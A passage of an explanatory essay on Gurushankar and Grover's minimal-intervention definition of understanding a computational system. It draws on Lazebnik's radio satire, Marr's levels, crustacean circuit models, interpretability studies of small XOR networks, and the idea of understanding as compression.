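# Defining the understanding of a computational system as the ability to predict minimal interventions on it

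## What does it mean to ask whether a system is understood?

Reverse-engineering a system means working out how it works by studying the finished product, as engineers do with a rival's chip. Many neuroscientists describe their work on the brain in the same terms, but they have no agreed test for when that work is complete. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) proposes one. Under its definition, someone has reverse-engineered a circuit only if they can use a short summary of it to name the smallest set of changes inside the circuit that would turn its present behaviour into a desired one. The summary must be short so that storing the effect of every possible change in advance does not count.

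A test of this kind would be useful because more data does not settle whether a system is understood. In October 2024 researchers published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's whole brain. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, one of the project's papers, reports 139,255 neurons and about 15.1 million weighted connections. The roundworm *C. elegans*, the first animal with a connectome, has 302 neurons. Even with the fly's diagram, the researchers still had to ask which connections matter and how to simplify the diagram enough to analyse it. A companion paper, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, acknowledges that such diagrams have been controversial and that people still question the usefulness of such detailed wiring information.

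*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) repeats the verdict that earlier brain-mapping efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason it gives is that pieces of brain circuitry rarely match the steps of a mental ability one to one. *Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, argues on the other side that nobody could make real progress in reverse-engineering a microprocessor without its wiring diagram, and that neuroscience has spent decades attempting the equivalent. Both can be right, because a wiring diagram may be indispensable and still not show what each cell does with the signals it receives.

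Researchers can also simulate a system without understanding it. They can run an artificial neural network in full detail and inspect every number in it. Yet the neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli have pointed out that most people in machine learning would readily admit they do not understand such networks.

### Lazebnik's radio

The idea of judging understanding by what a person can do to a system owes much to Lazebnik's (2002) essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. The field was then producing about 10,000 papers a year. More than 23,000 papers had been published on a single protein, the tumour suppressor p53, yet what it does seemed only more mysterious. A senior colleague had warned Lazebnik that every field reaches a stage at which "the more facts we learn the less we understand the process we study".

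Lazebnik suspected a fault in the method. To test it on a problem with a known solution, he asked how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio if all they knew was that it should play music. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a reasonably complex signalling pathway in a cell, and like the pathway, it turns one kind of signal into another.

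They would begin by securing funds for a large supply of identical working radios. They would open these up and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios at close range with metal particles and look for the ones that malfunction. A lucky postdoc finds a wire whose loss stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire turns out to lead to a long extendable object, which becomes the Most Important Component, or Mic. A graduate student elsewhere then finds a graphite object without which some radios fall silent, shows that those radios play perfectly well without Mic, and calls it the Really Important Component, or Ric. The two camps fight until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. (Mic and Ric are presumably two aerials for different wavebands, which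 an engineer would have seen at once.)

The biologists end up with a catalogue of all the parts, their connections, and the effect of removing each one. This is sometimes enough to repair a radio. If a part that is red in working radios is black in the broken one and smells of burnt paint, replacing it will probably bring the music back. Lazebnik thinks this kind of success explains the drug industry's faith in finding a single target for each disease. But the old radio, like a living cell, also has tunable parts, and it can fail because several of them are slightly out of adjustment. These parts look normal and are connected normally, so the catalogue doesn't reveal the fault, and the biologists would need luck to fix it.

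A trained repairman would not, and Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. A biologist's diagram typically has a favourite protein in the middle and two-way arrows to everything else. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols, so any other engineer reads it the same way and can recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. It also gives quantities, such as the capacitance of a capacitor, whereas the biologists had recorded the capacitor's colour. Engineers can use these quantities to calculate what a given adjustment will do. Lazebnik therefore calls for a formal, quantitative language in biology.

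Lazebnik expected the objection that cells are too complex for this. He answered that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a harder one. He added that "complex" is partly a word for what we do not yet understand, since the inside of a radio overwhelms a biologist but an engineer understands it easily. He also expected the objection that biologists know too little to write such descriptions, and replied that without a formal description they may not know what to measure.

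The essay is a satire and proves nothing about real laboratories, and Lazebnik admits to some exaggeration. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later ran a real version with a microprocessor. The comparison between a radio and a cell also has limits. Schultz (2023), an electrical engineer turned microbiologist, points out in *Learning Biology from the Radio* that a radio comes with an instruction manual and a cell does not. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, adds that evolution leaves relics, and imagines aliens who learn every electronic detail of a smartphone but still cannot explain why the keyboard starts with QWERTY, because the reason lies in the history of typewriters. Kamoun's example counts against the hope that an engineer's description would explain everything about an organism. It is a weaker objection to using repair as a test of understanding, since someone can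 fix a radio without knowing why its designers laid it out as they did.

### What the 2021 proposal was for

Gurushankar and Grover, both at Carnegie Mellon University, took from Lazebnik the idea that understanding a system means being able to fix it, and the demand for formal language. They ask what end goal neuroscientists *should* aim for when they reverse-engineer a circuit.

Developments in medicine help explain the timing of the definition. Surgeons had begun to implant electrodes for long periods in patients with severe depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, addiction or obesity, which Gurushankar and Grover class as disorders of the brain's reward network. Engineers were also testing much smaller devices in animals, including injectable electronics. Anyone who plans such a treatment has to decide where to place the implants, when to activate them and what effect they should have,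 and the definition is an abstract version of that decision. It requires the *smallest* set of changes partly because each additional site in a brain may mean more surgery. But Gurushankar and Grover found no natural reason to look for minimal changes in artificial neural networks, which matters for anyone who wants to apply their test to AI.

The paper first circulated in October 2021. Almost three years later, Grover gave a fifteen-minute talk on it at NeurIT, a workshop on information theory and the brain. dblp's bibliographic listing *ISIT 2024* (2024) includes it among the workshop papers of the IEEE International Symposium on Information Theory in Athens, dated 7 July 2024.

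### Networks, behaviour and interventions

The proposal defines a computational system as a network of nodes, each of which repeatedly takes in values from other nodes or from outside, applies a fixed rule to them, and stores the result for other nodes to use. A node can represent a neuron, a brain region or a logic gate. The system's input-output behaviour is the mapping from each possible input to the resulting output, regardless of the steps in between.

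A stairwell lamp with two switches is a small example. It should light when exactly one switch is up. Here are two networks that control it this way, each with three nodes that send 1 or 0.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 sends 1 when | at least one switch is up | only the left switch is up |
| Node 2 sends 1 when | the switches are not both up | only the right switch is up |
| The lamp node turns the lamp on when | nodes 1 and 2 both send 1 | node 1 or node 2 sends 1 |

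Someone who can only flip the switches and look at the lamp will never tell A from B, because their input-output behaviour is identical.

Suppose this person opens network A and only observes the nodes. As long as nobody raises both switches, node 1 sends 1 exactly when the lamp is on, so the person cannot tell by observation alone whether node 1 drives the lamp, the lamp drives node 1, or something else drives both. An intervention is a change made inside the system. If the person holds node 1 at 0 and the lamp stays dark for every setting of the switches, then node 1 drives the lamp. In the formal definition, each intervention replaces the rule of one node at one time step. The time step doesn't matter here because signals pass through the lamp networks only once.

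Now suppose the owner of the building wants the lamp to light only when both switches are up. In network A, one intervention is enough. Node 2 sends 0 only when both switches are up, so the lamp node just needs a new rule, "turn the lamp on when node 2 sends 0". In network B, the first two nodes both send 0 whether both switches are up or both are down, so no new rule at the lamp node could tell the two cases apart. Changing node 1 alone also fails, because node 2 would still light the lamp when only the right switch was up. Changing node 2 alone fails because node 1 would still light it when only the left switch was up. Two interventions do work: make node 1 send 1 only when both switches are up, and make the lamp node ignore node 2. So although the two networks behave identically, the smallest change that produces the new behavior is one intervention in A and two in B.

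Lazebnik's biologists intervened constantly, pulling out parts and shooting at radios, but they could not work out beforehand which change would have the effect they wanted. Gurushankar and Grover require that ability in the form of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. It can compute whatever an ordinary program can, so "Turing machine" here can be read as "any program". For the lamp, it could be a few lines of code that take the owner's wish and return the list of nodes to change and their new rules. The definition requires a program because a looser summary can leave out knowledge that its user must supply. A one-page description of a brain circuit looks short, but if only an expert with years of training can use it, much of the knowledge is in the expert. A program has to contain everything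 needed to get from the wish to the answer, and one can count its length in bits.

### What, how, and how to change it

The best-known account of what it takes to understand an information-processing system comes from the vision scientist David Marr. His book *Vision* (1982) separates three levels and illustrates them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level concerns the problem: what the device computes, and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds. It adds because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions, taken together, define addition mathematically. At the middle level are a way of representing the numbers and an algorithm that works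 on them, for instance Arabic numerals, added from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register's transistors, and Marr mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe. (An earlier version, by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, with one for mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware.)

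The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing the answer at one level may help little with the next. Marr thought the top level was the most important and the most neglected. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, because we need aerodynamics to make sense of the feathers. In these terms, the two lamp networks solve the same problem with different algorithms, and an electrician could build either one from relays or transistors.

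Gurushankar and Grover accept the distinction between what a system computes and how it does so, but they find Marr's account "too vague to quantify reverse engineering in a formal sense". Marr offers no procedure for checking a researcher's claim to know a circuit's algorithm. So they add a question whose answer can be checked, namely how to change what the system does.

That question can sometimes be answered without knowing how the system works. Kamoun sees this as an advantage, since programmers write new phone apps with little grasp of the phone's electronics, and biologists can edit an organism's genome without deeply understanding its complexity. But if any successful change counted as proof of understanding, the test would be far too easy. The owner of the stairwell could have network B torn out and replaced with a new circuit, knowing only what the lamp should do. Asking for the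 smallest change rules this out, because the electrician must find two changes that together suffice and be sure that no single change would. With three nodes, the electrician could still do this by trying every combination. In a large network, there are far too many combinations for a short program to list, so the program has to use some information about how the network works.

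## Why is reproducing a system's behaviour not enough?

A simpler test of understanding would be whether a researcher can build a model that gives the same output as the system for every input. Gurushankar and Grover call building such a model perhaps the simplest kind of reverse engineering. The test would measure input-output fidelity, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches the system's.

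### The case for a good copy

Anyone can measure a model's fidelity by running the model and the system on the same inputs and counting how often their outputs agree. Two people with opposite theories of how the system works will get the same count, and a bad model's failures will be easy to see.

Many patients also need a device that faithfully reproduces a system's behaviour. A cochlear or retinal prosthesis replaces a damaged part of the nervous system with a device that has healthy input-output behaviour, and researchers have attempted the same for memory. As long as a cochlear prosthesis lets the patient hear, it doesn't matter whether its internal workings resemble those of an ear.

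Researchers can use a faithful model to predict what the system would do with an input that is too slow, expensive or dangerous to try on the real system. Such a model may even be instructive, since one description of a behaviour can be much easier to grasp than another, as Gurushankar and Grover acknowledge in a footnote. They object that such a model may be enough to show *what* a system computes but leaves out *how* it does so.

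### The lookup table and the simulation

The standard counterexample is a lookup table, which lists every possible input next to its output. For a system with four on-off inputs, the table has 16 rows. It reproduces the system's behaviour perfectly, but nobody could learn from it how the system gets from input to output. In an argument about consciousness, Ma and Kanai (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that a lookup table and a recurrent neural system (one with feedback loops) can give the same outputs across a range of inputs although their internal organisation differs radically.

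Such tables are impossible for any system worth studying. Each additional on-off input doubles the number of rows, so a system with 300 inputs would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a defender of fidelity who rejects the table because of its size is requiring a model to be compact as well as faithful. The 2021 definition adds the same requirement by limiting the length of the summary.

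Artificial neural networks, which researchers can simulate exactly, are a more realistic case. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) imagine that neuroscientists can measure every connection and every cell's activity in a circuit. Researchers who work with artificial networks, they point out, are already in this position. These researchers know all the connections, the behaviour of each unit, the rule used to train the network and every training example, and they can perform virtually any experiment. Yet Gao and Ganguli write that "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us".

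Gao and Ganguli think a simulation falls short because running it may be the only way its owner can predict what the system will do. They prefer a benchmark from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a physical theory if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Physicists understand aspects of fluid flow in this sense, because they can say a good deal about a particular flow without computing it. Gao and Ganguli could list a few comparable results for artificial networks, such as how the complexity of the functions a network can compute grows with its number of layers. For the brain, they hope for a hierarchy of simplified models that would show which biological details matter for a given behaviour.

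Feynman's benchmark identifies what a bare simulation lacks, but it is hard to turn into a test because it doesn't specify what one should be able to say without solving the equations, or how much. The minimal-intervention definition can be read as one way to specify this, since it requires being able to say which changes would produce a given behaviour.

### Two circuits that behave identically

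The stairwell lamp in the previous section showed that two networks with the same behaviour can need different numbers of interventions. Those networks used different algorithms, but a smaller difference is enough to change the number of interventions needed.

Take a system with four on-off inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and two outputs. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, OR when at least one is, and AND only when both are.

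- System A has three nodes. One computes *x* = *a* XOR *b* and sends the result to both output nodes, which compute *x* AND *c* and *x* AND *d*.
- System B has four nodes. Two separate nodes each compute *a* XOR *b*. One feeds an output node that combines it with *c*, and the other feeds an output node that combines it with *d*.

Systems A and B carry out the same steps in the same order, except that A computes *x* once and shares it, while B computes it twice. Their lookup tables are identical for all 16 inputs, so each is a perfect copy of the other by the standard of fidelity.

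Suppose someone wants OR in place of XOR in both outputs. The new behaviour differs from the old in only three of the 16 cases, when *a* and *b* are both 1 and at least one of *c* and *d* is 1. In A, changing the shared node's rule to *a* OR *b* is enough, so the change takes one intervention. B needs two, one at each XOR node, because both outputs have to change and each of the four nodes influences only one output.

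Which system is easier to change depends on the change. Suppose the person wants OR in the first output only. In B this takes one intervention, at the XOR node that feeds the first output. In A no set of interventions will do it, because the shared node would have to signal three different cases to the output nodes (neither *a* nor *b* is 1, exactly one is, or both are), and a node that sends only 0 or 1 can distinguish only two.

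| Desired change | Smallest number of interventions in A | Smallest number in B |
|---|---|---|
| OR instead of XOR in both outputs | 1 | 2 |
| OR instead of XOR in the first output only | impossible | 1 |
| First output always 0 | 1 | 1 |

So the input-output behaviour of a system does not determine its minimum intervention set, or even whether one exists. An engineer who built B as a model of A, checked it on every input and then used it to plan the OR change would plan to change two sites when changing one would be enough.

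### Explanation and intervention in philosophy

Philosophers of science had connected explanation with intervention well before 2021, and Gurushankar and Grover name two of them as precedents. One of them, James Woodward, argues that explanations should describe what a system would do after an intervention as well as what it does now. For example, a falling barometer predicts storms well, but nobody can prevent a storm by pushing the needle back up. Someone who knows only that the two go together can predict the weather but can't explain it.

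Carl Craver makes a similar distinction in neuroscience. He calls a model "phenomenally adequate" if it fits the phenomenon, though it may only describe or summarise it. An explanatory model should also give its users some control over the phenomenon. In Craver's terms, B is a phenomenally adequate model of A because it fits everything A does, but it misleads anyone who wants to change A.

The 2021 proposal requires more than either philosopher does. Woodward asks what would result from a given intervention, whereas Gurushankar and Grover ask for the smallest intervention that would produce a desired result. Someone who could answer Woodward's question for every possible intervention could in principle answer theirs too, by going through all the interventions until one worked.

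### Twenty million model stomachs

A and B are contrived, and they prove only that a system's behaviour can fail to determine the smallest intervention on it. Whether this also happens in nervous systems is an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In one of its patterns, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of cells fire in bursts in a fixed, repeating order.

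In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the properties of the cells and their connections must be set to produce this rhythm. They built a simplified circuit of three model neurons, one for each group, and seven synapses. For each synapse they tried five or six strengths, from no connection to one strong enough to more or less determine the receiving cell's voltage. They also used five or six versions of each neuron, with different mixtures of ion channels. They simulated every combination, 20,250,000 circuits, which took several months.

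About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard. They used recordings from 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed only if all 15 fell within the normal range. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all the circuits.

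These circuits had little else in common. All 150 possible combinations of model neurons appeared among them. Six of the seven synapses ranged over the full scale of strengths, and only one was tightly constrained; it has to be weak, as it is in the real animal. When Prinz and colleagues narrowed the search to circuits within 10% of a chosen example on all 15 features, they still found hundreds of matches for a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and most synapses still varied across the whole range.

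Other models have given similar results. Gao and Ganguli cite work on the network that controls cell division in yeast, in which researchers counted an enormous number of networks that would produce the same cycle. In a more recent study of pyloric circuits, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, the model circuits had to match one another closely in timing, but seven of their 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94% of the permitted values.

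Critics have questioned what this implies about living animals. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, uses their own experiments and models to examine the conclusion that real circuits are built from widely varying parameters. That dispute is about how much real lobsters differ from one another, but the argument about fidelity requires only that many different circuits *could* produce the rhythm. A researcher who had matched only the rhythm would then not know which of those circuits the animal had.

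A more serious limitation is that Prinz and colleagues compared rhythms under one set of conditions, and the rhythms were similar, not identical. They note that real circuits must also work when various chemicals alter the properties of their cells, a requirement that might rule out many of the candidates.

### What happens when the circuits are disturbed

Later work from Eve Marder's laboratory suggests that circuits with similar rhythms often respond differently to the same disturbance, so the differences inside them can matter to anyone planning an intervention.

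Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built 36 models of the pyloric circuit in which the three groups of cells keep firing in order from 10°C to 25°C, while the rhythm speeds up with temperature as it does in crabs. Above 25°C, the models failed in different ways. Some fell silent, some produced small oscillations without spikes, and others became irregular.

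Alonso and Marder also deleted single ionic currents, the flows of charged particles that make a neuron fire. In one model, deleting one potassium current badly disrupted the rhythm at 10°C but left it almost normal at 25°C. In another, deleting a different potassium current only slowed the rhythm at 10°C but silenced the whole circuit at 25°C. For most currents, about half of the 36 models responded differently to complete deletion at the two temperatures. Someone who wanted to stop the rhythm by removing a single current would therefore need to know more than what the rhythm looked like.

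Some effects of interventions are also consistent across models. Deleting one current, known as H, silenced the models at both temperatures. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, generated 100 models with similar rhythms and changed their parameters at random, by up to 100% of the starting value. The models differed in how much change they could tolerate, but all of them were more sensitive to changes in the currents within their cells than to changes in the synapses between them. So a researcher who did not know which of the 100 circuits an animal had could still predict something about the effect of an intervention. But the models also share a wiring diagram and the same kinds of currents, so the prediction does not rest on their similar rhythms alone. And Fournier and colleagues found the pattern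 by perturbing the models, so someone who only compared outputs would have missed it.

Experiments on real crabs support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* (2018), Haley, Hampton and Marder bathed 15 stomatogastric ganglia in increasingly acidic or alkaline saline. The pyloric rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to pH 8.8, but at the extremes the ganglia responded differently from one another. At pH 10.4, for example, one kept a strong rhythm while another's was slow and weak. Haley and colleagues think this is probably because each animal produces a similar rhythm with a different set of conductances. However, the ganglia already differed noticeably in normal saline, so the experiment did not start with 15 systems that behaved the same way.

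### One network with thousands of explanations

The stomach models are different systems that behave the same way. A difficulty also arises with a single system, even when researchers can see every part of it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this difficulty in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms people can follow. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they asked whether the field's own standards single out one explanation of a network's behaviour.

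So that they could check every possibility, they trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. Then they tried the field's two main strategies on it.

One strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that can produce the behaviour on its own, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues listed all the possible circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then worked out which logic gates each neuron in a circuit could be computing, given its activity. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

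The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it might be running. This standard is stricter because researchers have to intervene: they change a value inside the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR, the same ones that the two lamp networks in the previous section use. Both matched the trained network perfectly, in 159 different ways between them.

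Further experiments showed the same problem in other networks. The median number of explanations under the circuit strategy rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Nobody can count all the explanations for a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that such models might be different, but they think anyone who expects this should show why.

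Many of these explanations contradict one another, since they attribute different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different parts of it. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues mention stricter standards, such as causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states. They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations may be fine as long as each lets its user predict and control the network.

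The minimal-intervention definition is a demanding version of this pragmatic reply. The smallest set of changes that would turn the trained XOR network into an AND network depends on the network, not on which explanation someone prefers. An explanation fails if it leads its user to a larger set of changes or to one that doesn't work. More than one explanation can pass, as long as each always leads to a smallest set. Méloux and colleagues did not test their explanations this way, so it is unknown how many of the 45,543 would pass.

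### Stricter tests of fidelity

Much of this criticism applies to the weak version of the fidelity test that researchers use in practice, which compares a model with a system on a sample of inputs and can easily mislead. For example, the XOR and OR versions of system A agree on 13 of the 16 inputs, so a tester whose sample left out the other three would take one version for a perfect copy of the other. Agreement on *all* inputs is much harder to achieve. Requiring it would prevent this mistake and rule out many models that have merely been fitted to data, but it would not distinguish A from B, which agree on every input.

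The better reply is to demand fidelity under perturbation as well, so that the model must match the system both when it is left alone and when someone changes its parts. This separates A from B, because holding the shared node of A at 0 keeps both outputs at 0 whatever the inputs are, and no single node of B has that effect. But the tester must then decide which part of the model corresponds to which part of the system, and so can no longer treat either one as a black box. A defender of fidelity who makes this reply has accepted most of what Woodward and Craver wanted.

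The choice of perturbations in the test matters a great deal, because success with one family of perturbations is weak evidence of success with another. Alonso and Marder's 36 models had all passed one such test by keeping their rhythm across a 15-degree temperature range, but they behaved differently from one another when the temperature rose further or a current was removed. The 159 perfect matches in the XOR network had also passed a test that used interventions.

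Even a model that matches the system under *every* possible change to its nodes may not be enough for understanding. An exact simulation of an artificial network is such a model, and Gao and Ganguli said that it does not amount to understanding. The example of A and B is no objection to the simulation, which contains the answer to every question about minimal interventions, but its owner may be able to find those answers only by trial and error. In a network of 100 nodes that each combine two on-off signals, every node has 15 alternative rules, so there are about 57 trillion ways to change five nodes at once. Someone who understood the network should be able to find the right five changes without trying them all.

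## What does the minimal-intervention definition require?

To find the right changes without trying them all, a person needs an accurate account of the network that is much shorter than a record of every trial. Gurushankar and Grover therefore describe reverse engineering as "faithful summarization". A summary is faithful, in their sense, if it is enough to predict minimum intervention sets, and economical if it takes few bits to write down.

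Either requirement is easy to meet without the other. A complete simulation of a brain circuit is faithful but enormous. The sentence "this circuit controls appetite" is short, but it doesn't help a surgeon decide where to place an electrode. The 2021 paper combines the two requirements in five numbered definitions.

### The system and its behaviour

Definition 1 describes a computational system, *C*, as a finite directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way links. The nodes handle symbols from a set of real numbers, *S*, called the alphabet. The alphabet must contain 0, but it can be as small as {0, 1} or as large as the set of all fractions.

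Each node stores one symbol. A clock starts at time 0, and at every tick each node replaces its symbol with one computed from its own symbol, the symbols of the nodes that link to it, and at most one symbol of outside input. If a node uses *n* symbols in all, its rule is a function from *Sⁿ* to *S*, where *S* is the set of symbols. Some of the nodes are output nodes, and the first nonzero symbols they send make up the system's output. A 0 from an output node means no output yet, so a computation can run for several steps before it produces an answer. The system's source code consists of the graph and the rules of all its nodes.

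The model builds on *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2020), in which Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, from the same university, wanted to track how information about a stimulus travels through the brain. They drew a separate copy of every node for each time step and allowed links only from one step to the next, so a signal going round a loop becomes a path forward in time. They deliberately left out interventions, and they listed "reverse engineering" the brain among the questions that nobody had yet properly posed. Their nodes could send different symbols along different links, whereas a node in the 2021 version stores only one symbol, which every node it links to reads. This difference affects one of the counts below.

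Definition 2 is the input-output behaviour, as before. Call the present behaviour *f*.

Under Definition 3, an intervention changes one node's rule at one time step, so a five-node network that runs for ten steps has 50 places to intervene. At each place, a node that reads four symbols from the alphabet {0, 1} could follow any of 65,536 rules. The new rule can only use the symbols the node already receives, so an intervention can make a node ignore one of its neighbours but can't add a link. Making a node follow a new rule for ten steps takes ten interventions.

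### Why a target is a class of behaviours

Anyone who claims to have reverse-engineered a system must specify which changes they can bring about. They do this with a collection *H* of targets. Each target has a label *p* and is a class of behaviours, *Fₚ*, any of which is acceptable.

Gurushankar and Grover use classes of behaviours because an approximate solution is often good enough, and because several solutions may be equally good. In treating addiction, for example, any behaviour of the reward network that removes the reward of the addictive stimulus might be enough. The classes can overlap, since two behaviours may be equivalent for one purpose but not for another.

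The choice of class can change how many interventions are needed. In lamp network B, from the first section, the owner who wanted the lamp to light *only* when both switches are up needed two. If the owner instead wants it to light when both are up and doesn't mind what it does otherwise, eight of the 16 possible behaviours qualify, and one intervention is enough. That intervention makes node 1 send 1 whenever the left switch is up, regardless of the right switch.

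The choice of *H* also determines how strong a claim of understanding is. Gurushankar and Grover point out that someone who can steer a circuit to any behaviour has shown more understanding than a clinic would need for one particular treatment.

### The agent, the program and the oracle

Definition 4 introduces the agent, *A*, which can be a human or a machine. The agent reads the source code of *C* and the collection *H*, and writes a summary, which is a program of at most *M* bits. The summary takes a label *p* and returns a set of interventions, *Z*, or the answer "no solution".

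The agent can study the whole system for as long as it likes, but the program has to answer using only what fits into *M* bits. Gurushankar and Grover acknowledge that assuming access to the source code is optimistic. For a brain, it might require noiseless measurements of every part, which current techniques are very far from providing. They make the assumption anyway because an agent with limited and noisy measurements would have a harder task.

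The program can also query an oracle up to *Q* times. In each query, it submits a set of interventions and the label of a target class, and the oracle reports whether the altered system's behaviour belongs to that class. Each query is in effect one experiment on the real system, with a yes-or-no result. *Q* has to be small, because a program with trillions of queries could try one set of interventions after another.

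Definition 5 puts the pieces together. Write *f*(*Z*) for the system's behaviour after the interventions in *Z*. An agent has (*H*, *L*, *M*, *Q*)-reverse-engineered *C* if, for every label *p* in *H*, its program does the following:

- If some set of at most *L* interventions puts *f*(*Z*) in *Fₚ*, the program returns such a set, and no set with fewer interventions does the same.
- Otherwise, it returns "no solution".

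| Parameter | What it fixes | The claim is stronger if it is |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | The targets the program must handle | larger |
| *L* | The largest number of interventions it must be able to find | larger |
| *M* | The greatest length of the program, in bits | smaller |
| *Q* | The greatest number of oracle queries for each target | smaller |

Gurushankar and Grover treat understanding as a matter of degree, measured by how much someone can compress the description of a system while keeping it faithful. Under this definition, anyone who claims to have reverse-engineered a system must therefore say how far. If two people handle the same targets with the same *L* and *Q*, the one with the shorter program understands the system better. The definition sets no threshold for how small *M* must be before someone counts as an expert.

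"No solution" means that *L* interventions are not enough, even if a larger number would be. System B in the previous section needs two interventions to turn XOR into OR in both outputs, so the correct answer for that target is "no solution" if *L* is 1, and the two XOR nodes with their new rules if *L* is 2. Without this option, the program would have to propose something even when nothing within the limit works. A surgeon who can safely place only one implant, for example, needs to know if no single site will work. "No solution" is hard to get right because it is correct only if every set of up to *L* interventions fails, whereas a proposed set can be confirmed by trying it.

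If a system already behaves as desired, the program should return the empty set, because no interventions are needed.

### Understanding as compression

The limit on *M* reflects an old idea about what makes a theory worth having. In 1686 Leibniz observed that any finite set of points has an equation that passes through all of them, but that the equation will be extremely complex if the points are random. The mathematician Hermann Weyl later concluded that if laws may be as complex as we like, the notion of a law becomes empty, because some law will always fit.

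Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, which Gurushankar and Grover cite, makes this idea measurable under the slogan "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" Chaitin treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts, and its complexity as the program's length in bits. Any set of facts can be printed by a program of about the same length, but that program doesn't count as a theory, because one like it would exist whatever the facts were. A theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the facts it explains.

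In the 2021 definition, the facts are the right answers for all the targets in *H*. The program that prints them is a stored table of answers, and a summary is an achievement to the extent that it is shorter than this table. Chaitin calls a program "elegant" if no shorter program in the same language has the same output, and shows that it takes an *N*-bit theory to prove that a particular *N*-bit program is elegant. This implies that a researcher can prove that *M* bits are enough by producing a program of that length, but will often be unable to prove that no shorter one exists.

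In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld applies the idea to people. He recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic to write it out quickly in an exam. Forgetting one step in the middle would have left the student lost. An experienced logician remembers much less, perhaps the general strategy and the rules of the system, and works out the rest. On Wilkenfeld's account, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. This requires a stored description and a process for unpacking it, and a program contains both.

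Wilkenfeld earlier defended a theory closer to Lazebnik's, in which understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways, for example to correct small mistakes in a proof. Wilkenfeld now thinks this is not sufficient, because someone could correct the proof with a memorised repair procedure that is more complicated than the proof. This is a good argument for some limit on *M*, because the ability to fix a system shows little understanding if the instructions for fixing it are longer than a description of the system.

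But a short description isn't always illuminating. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions. Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have made the catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand, but would have understood the planets no better.

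Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is only the "representational shadow" of understanding. Someone who understands a subject has a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, and doesn't need to store separately what the model lets them predict. Formally, a model compresses data if stating the model and recording whatever it fails to predict takes fewer bits in total than the raw data. Shorthand can also meet this condition, so meeting it doesn't prove understanding.

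One remedy is to specify what the short description must be useful for. For machine learning, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) counts a pattern in data as real only if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and supports predictions that are clearly better than chance. The 2021 definition has the same structure, but the predictions must be of minimal interventions. A shorthand copy of a wiring diagram would be shorter than the original, but its owner would still have to work out which nodes to change. The program has to output that answer, though limiting its length may not prevent it from finding the answer by a long search.

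### A message on a grid

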